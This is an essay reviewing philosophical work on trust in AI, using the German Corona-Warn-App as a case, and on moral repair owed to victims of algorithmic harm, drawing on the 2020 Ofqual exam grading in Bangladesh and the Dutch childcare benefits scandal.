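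This is a good argument against relying on labels alone, but it is less useful to a hospital choosing between two programs. A well-run democracy can still produce a bad program, and most people will never have time to take part in decisions about the software that affects them. They need a shortcut, and a label backed by inspections and penalties might be a reasonable one. The culture that Rieder and his co-authors describe would then be needed to keep the inspectors honest.

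### The Corona-Warn-App

The German contact-tracing app of 2020 was a concrete test of this account of trust. In a centralised design, a server collects information about who has met whom and works out who is at risk, while in a decentralised design each phone does this for its owner. Kutschera writes in *Die Corona Warn App eine Zwischenbewertung* that after Google, Apple and the hackers' association Chaos Computer Club had pushed for a decentralised app, the government announced on 28 April that Telekom and SAP would develop one. It was available from 16 June.

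*Trusting the Corona-Warn-App?* (2021) is about the debate over the app. THE NEW INSTITUTE's page *Judith Simon* lists the article among Simon's publications but names no co-authors. Rieder was very probably one, since the article came out six weeks before the chapter on trustworthy AI and presents the same view of people and machines.

Its first claim is that trust is worth having only if it goes to those who deserve it, which recalls Rieder's objection to the Commission's data policy. The second is that trust and trustworthiness come in degrees and have both an epistemic and a moral side. Someone might trust SAP to write good code but doubt that a minister will resist using the data for something else. The third is that people have to trust the combination of software and humans, not the app alone, and that everyone in that combination has duties, including those who take part in the public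 debate.

Research on the app's users partly supports this. *Psychological factors shaping public responses to COVID-19 digital contact tracing technologies* found that trust in the app's security played a crucial role in whether people downloaded it. It also cited studies in Britain, Germany and France in which people who trusted their government were more willing to accept or use such apps. People who don't know a technology seem to judge it partly by who is behind it, but the same habit would lead them to download a bad app from a government they liked. These studies measure trust but don't establish whether the app deserved it.

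The philosophers van Basshuysen and White argue that Germany chose the wrong design, because a centralised app would have worked better against the virus without causing much more serious problems for data protection. If they are right, people in the public debate favoured the design that looked more respectful of privacy and gave too little weight to whether it would stop infections. The two-sided account of trustworthiness can explain what went wrong, because an app that protects data but prevents few infections is only partly trustworthy. But it doesn't settle how much privacy a country should give up for a more effective app, so, as with COMPAS, people can agree on a list of values and still disagree about the decision.

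### A separate kind of trust

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to exclude machines from the things people can trust. Matthias Braun, Hannah Bleher and Patrik Hummel point out that people speak of trusting a prosthesis, a guide dog or an institution. Institutions are made up of people, so they fit Rieder and Simon's view quite well, and a guide dog may have something like goodwill. The prosthesis is the difficult case, although a critic could say that its wearer relies on it and uses the word "trust" loosely.

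Zanotti and colleagues think "trustworthy AI" has to mean more than reliable AI, because an accurate system can still be unfair, opaque or disrespectful of people's autonomy. They argue that philosophers who require human motives for trust have to give up the term and settle for "reliable AI", while those who define trust by performance alone leave out ethics. They therefore propose two kinds of trust, one for people and one for AI. Both require reliability and help a vulnerable person cope with risk. Trust in a person also requires goodwill or a sense of duty on that person's part, while trust in an AI system also requires features such as fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy.

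This proposal's advantage is that it lets people compare machines. Suppose one company sells two skin-cancer programs to the same hospital, and only one works equally well on all skin colours. The people are the same in both cases, so the difference in trustworthiness must come from the software. Rieder and Simon can accept this because they count the software as part of what people trust, and the two sides would probably give the hospital the same advice.

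If the program fails, a patient can say on Zanotti's view that the program itself was untrustworthy. On Rieder and Simon's view, she must also name the people who built it, approved it or chose to use it. Their view is less convenient, but it makes it harder for a company to blame its software. Simon still held it in 2024, when she said in a lecture to an audience from Germany's AI service centres that it makes sense to speak of trust in AI only if AI means the whole system of people and technology.

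## What is owed to people after an algorithm has harmed them

Rieder's papers with Simon and Wong up to 2021 are mostly about preventing harm through better design, rules and scrutiny. In *After Harm*, Wong and Rieder consider people who have already been harmed. They argue that an organisation can shut down a harmful system, reverse its decisions and pay compensation, and still owe the victims something. They call what is still owed moral repair, the philosopher Margaret Walker's term for restoring trust, hope and moral relations after a wrong.

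### Why prevention is not enough

Rules for AI mostly cover what organisations should do before anything goes wrong. The EU's expert guidelines and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics mention redress for victims, but Wong and Rieder find no real detail about it. Such documents seem to treat redress as a simple procedure in which somebody reports a mistake, an investigator traces its cause, and the organisation corrects it or pays. But victims can't always say exactly what the system did to them, and an auditor may be unable to trace it.

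Safeguards will also fail sometimes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, meaning that their parts affect one another in ways nobody foresaw and that faults spread before anyone can stop them. For example, a wrong income figure in a tax database might stop a family's benefits and start debt collection before a clerk has looked at the file. Wong and Rieder think modern algorithmic systems have both features. They add that some organisations accept harm as a by-product, and that some people use algorithms to cause it.

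In the short conference version, Wong and Rieder therefore ask for rules that "acknowledge the inevitability of residual risk". This conclusion doesn't depend on Perrow's theory, since even a simple system can fail and its victims will need a response.

The usual responses address only part of the problem. Withdrawing a system prevents further damage but doesn't repair existing damage. Reversing a decision is meant to return the victim to her earlier position, and compensation makes up for what she can't get back. Wong and Rieder call this approach transactional because it treats harm as a loss to be offset. It overlooks the difference between losing something and suffering an injustice. A person who gets her money back may still want those responsible to admit that they had no right to treat her that way.

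### The 2020 exam grades in Bangladesh

The main example is the grading of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams that students take in more than 160 countries. For *The Algorithmic Imprint*, Ehsan, Singh and colleagues (2022) interviewed 33 students and 14 teachers in Bangladesh, most of them in Dhaka, and had about a hundred informal conversations. Wong and Rieder rely on this study and collected no data of their own.

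When the pandemic made exams impossible, Ofqual, the British regulator, and the exam boards replaced them with calculated grades. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject, without ties. A formula then adjusted the grades, partly based on the school's past results, so a strong student could get a lower grade because earlier students had done badly. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a data and AI research organisation, in England the method also favoured private schools, which tend to have smaller classes.

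The method was poorly suited to Bangladesh. Students there often do most of their studying in the month or two before an exam, and few schools had kept thorough records of earlier work. Schools improvised, for instance by setting online mock exams, but many students copied from the answer keys. Teachers had to submit their grades and rankings by mid-June, but the boards didn't explain the formula until about the end of July.

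The results came out on 11 August and set off protests around the world. Students couldn't reach the boards in Britain, so they blamed their teachers, one of whom had 83 missed calls in two hours. On 17 August the Cambridge board withdrew the calculated grades and promised that no student's grade would be lower than their teacher's estimate. All 33 students in the study ended up with the same grade or a better one.

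Even so, most of the people interviewed felt a deep sense of injustice. One student spoke of a "bad aftertaste", which Wong and Rieder misquote as a "bitter" one. Many students apologised to their teachers. One teacher said the flowers and apologies "meant the world" but remained angry with the boards for using teachers as "human shields". Another student complained that the boards never openly said they were removing the algorithm.

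Ehsan and colleagues call what an algorithm leaves behind its "algorithmic imprint", which includes practical traces as well as feelings. Nobody graded the students again from scratch, so the revised grades still came from teachers who had been forced to rank them. Every teacher said they would have graded differently without the ranking.

The case is weaker evidence against the usual remedies because the boards reversed their decision only in part and paid the teachers nothing for the extra work. The anger that remained doesn't show that a full reversal with compensation would also have failed. In the second round of interviews, the researchers also introduced the idea of an imprint and asked people to apply it to the events, which may have encouraged them to describe lasting effects. The students' apologies are better evidence for moral repair, though they helped the teacher who received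 them only in her relationship with her students.

### Walker's six tasks

Walker starts from the view that nobody can undo a wrong. People can only respond to it well or badly, and a good response brings the relationship into a morally acceptable state, which may differ from the old one. She lists six tasks, which Wong and Rieder adapt to algorithms. They suggest several steps for the Ofqual case but don't match each step to a task.

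| Walker's task | Closest step that Wong and Rieder propose for Ofqual | Further illustration, not from their paper |
|---|---|---|
| Place responsibility on those who did the wrong or share in it | A clear acceptance of responsibility | The boards say who decided to use schools' past results |
| Acknowledge and address the harm | Apologies to students and teachers | Teachers grade again without a ranking, and the boards pay them |
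| Restore the standards that the wrong put in doubt | A renewed commitment to fair grading | The boards rule that earlier students' results may not lower a grade |
| Rebuild trust in the standards and in people's respect for them | Assurances that it won't happen again | The boards publish any new formula before teachers submit grades |
| Nourish hope that people will deserve that trust | No separate step | An independent panel checks whether the boards keep their promises |
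| Reconnect wrongdoers and victims, as far as possible | Direct contact with students and teachers | Board officials go to Dhaka and listen to complaints |

Restoring trust and restoring hope are separate tasks because a person can lose one and keep the other. A student who no longer trusts the exam boards may still hope that a university or a court will treat her fairly. Walker also warns of a "second injury" when the community ignores a victim's complaint. Wong and Rieder therefore regard repair as necessary, and they expect neglect to erode trust in the authorities as well as in the algorithm.

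They cite no case in which an organisation carried out these tasks after an algorithmic failure. There is some evidence from medicine. In New Zealand, people harmed by surgical mesh could take part in a restorative process that included face-to-face meetings. An evaluation found that it worked for most people, according to *Humanising Government Inquiry*, a follow-up study of how the process eased or added to the harm. This evidence may not apply to algorithmic harm, because patients have usually met their surgeon, while a student in Dhaka knows the exam board only as a distant institution.

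*Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) describes a similar difficulty with AI companions. A user may feel betrayed when an update changes the companion's personality, but the company was never part of their conversations and can apologise only as a seller to a customer. In Bangladesh, one student described the exam fee as money paid "to my colonizer in the UK". She is unlikely to want the old relationship back. A morally acceptable relationship would probably require the boards to give Bangladeshi schools a say in grading, which is much more than an apology.

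It is also unclear when an organisation owes all this. Wong and Rieder say that money is insufficient particularly after serious wrongs, but they don't say how serious a wrong must be. An organisation surely doesn't owe public truth-telling when its navigation app makes someone late for work, but it is harder to decide what a bank owes when it wrongly refuses someone a mortgage.

### When nobody seems responsible

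The first task is often the hardest because philosophers usually hold people responsible only for what they could control and foresee. When many people have built a learning system, perhaps nobody meets those conditions, which leaves a "responsibility gap". Wong and Rieder tentatively propose "communal responsibility", without claiming that it closes the gap. Under their proposal, the community takes on the repair when individual responsibility is unclear or insufficient. The community recognises what the victims have suffered, reaffirms the standards and makes sure that somebody deals with the injustice.

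A company could take advantage of this by keeping its code secret and dividing the work among several contractors. Responsibility would then look unclear, and the public might end up looking after the victims. Wong and Rieder clearly don't intend this. Their first requirement is to identify those responsible, who may include developers, deployers and the people who authorised the system, and hold them to account. The community must also help ensure accountability, and wrongdoers who refuse to attempt repair make the harm worse.

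But they don't say who belongs to the community, who decides that the search for a culprit has failed, or whether the community can recover its costs from the company. In Bangladesh, students and teachers repaired their own relationship while the boards remained out of reach. A rule that relies on the community could make that outcome normal.

The Ofqual case is also an odd example because it has no obvious responsibility gap. Ehsan and colleagues note that the system involved no sophisticated machine learning. Officials chose a formula and its inputs, and they could have explained their choices.

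In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argued that AI creates too many responsible people, not too few. He starts with a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents may have no reason to blame the driver, but he owes them an answer, and it would be callous of him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they were careful. When a self-driving lorry hits someone, this could apply to programmers, testers and safety officials as well as the user.

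Wong and Rieder's proposal would be stronger if victims could demand acknowledgement and an explanation before anyone had proved fault. In practice, it would be hard to get useful answers from dozens of people who each played a small part. *Can we bridge AI’s responsibility gap at will?* considers whether a person could take responsibility simply by saying so. If so, a chief executive could answer for everyone.

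Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, doubt that an opaque system makes responsibility unclear. Investigators in aviation can rarely trace every cause of a failure, but they can still hold people responsible for decisions about design and use. In a lawsuit against the American insurer UnitedHealth, families allege that the company used a program with a 90 per cent error rate to deny care, expecting fewer than 1 per cent of patients to appeal. The company denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made the decisions with the program as a guide. In both accounts, people decided to use the program, and a court can ask them why without understanding all of the program's calculations.

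Victims may need such answers even if they never receive money. *Reactive Attitudes and AI-Agents* (2024) argues that AI can disrupt how people normally manage feelings such as resentment, and that victims can suffer a second harm in trying to make sense of the first, whether or not a responsibility gap exists. One of the Bangladeshi students said the idea of an imprint helped because it showed who was accountable.

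### How often repair happens

In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), Xiao, Zou and colleagues examined the responses to 1,060 incidents in a public repository of AI failures and controversies. They developed a list of ten types of response from 200 incidents, then used the language model GPT-4 Turbo to look for them in the whole collection. In a test against human coders, the model identified the responses correctly 87 per cent of the time.

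| Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Public statement by those responsible | 51.0% |
| Investigation | 33.7% |
| Start of legal action | 16.6% |
| Removal of content or product recall | 11.4% |
| Fines, criminal charges, dismissals or similar penalties | 10.8% |
| Change to the system's design | 10.6% |
| Public outcry | 9.0% |
| Change in law or policy | 7.5% |
| Compensation | 6.1% |
| Permanent end of a product or feature | 4.4% |

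Xiao and colleagues counted apologies together with denials and justifications, so their figure for public statements doesn't measure how often anyone apologised. The same category includes Air Canada, which acknowledged that its chatbot had misinformed a customer and promised to update it, and Tesla, which released vehicle logs to suggest that a driver had caused a crash. There was almost no evidence that anyone had consulted the people affected.

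These results support Wong and Rieder's complaint that victims get too little attention, but don't fit their description of withdrawal, reversal and compensation as the "prevailing" responses. Compensation and permanent withdrawal were the two rarest on the list, so many victims would be better off if they received even the ordinary remedies that Wong and Rieder consider insufficient. The real figures for both may be somewhat higher, since the repository relies mainly on news reports and will miss private settlements. Some incidents may also not have called for either remedy.

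### Related work from 2026

No full reply to *After Harm* seems to have appeared in 2026. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, cites it in one sentence, in a discussion of what organisations owe people who lost other options because of AI. Ji describes a security guard in Guangdong whose chatbot invented a publishing contract for his poems. He prepared for a meeting that never took place, then took more than 500 printed pages of chat to the company's office in Hangzhou and asked for an explanation. Moral repair would include that explanation, but it wouldn't restore the months he had spent on a false hope.

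Others give repair a more central role than Wong and Rieder, who still support designing systems to prevent bias. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams (2026) want to replace fairness with repair and redress as the basis of algorithmic ethics. *Can Data Work be Reparative?* (2026) describes making amends as setting shared standards that the people most affected can use to hold AI companies to account. The community would then have power over the company as well as a duty to help the victims.

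Frimpong's *AI Debris* (2026) shows why moral gestures also need practical follow-up. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning system to look for fraud in childcare benefits. It wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The cabinet publicly accepted responsibility by resigning in January 2021, but according to government reports that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received payments. Frimpong proposes a checklist for withdrawing a system, which would require an organisation to preserve the record of its decisions, let people contest them and name those who remain accountable. If companies had to do this, they would find it harder to leave the repair to the community.
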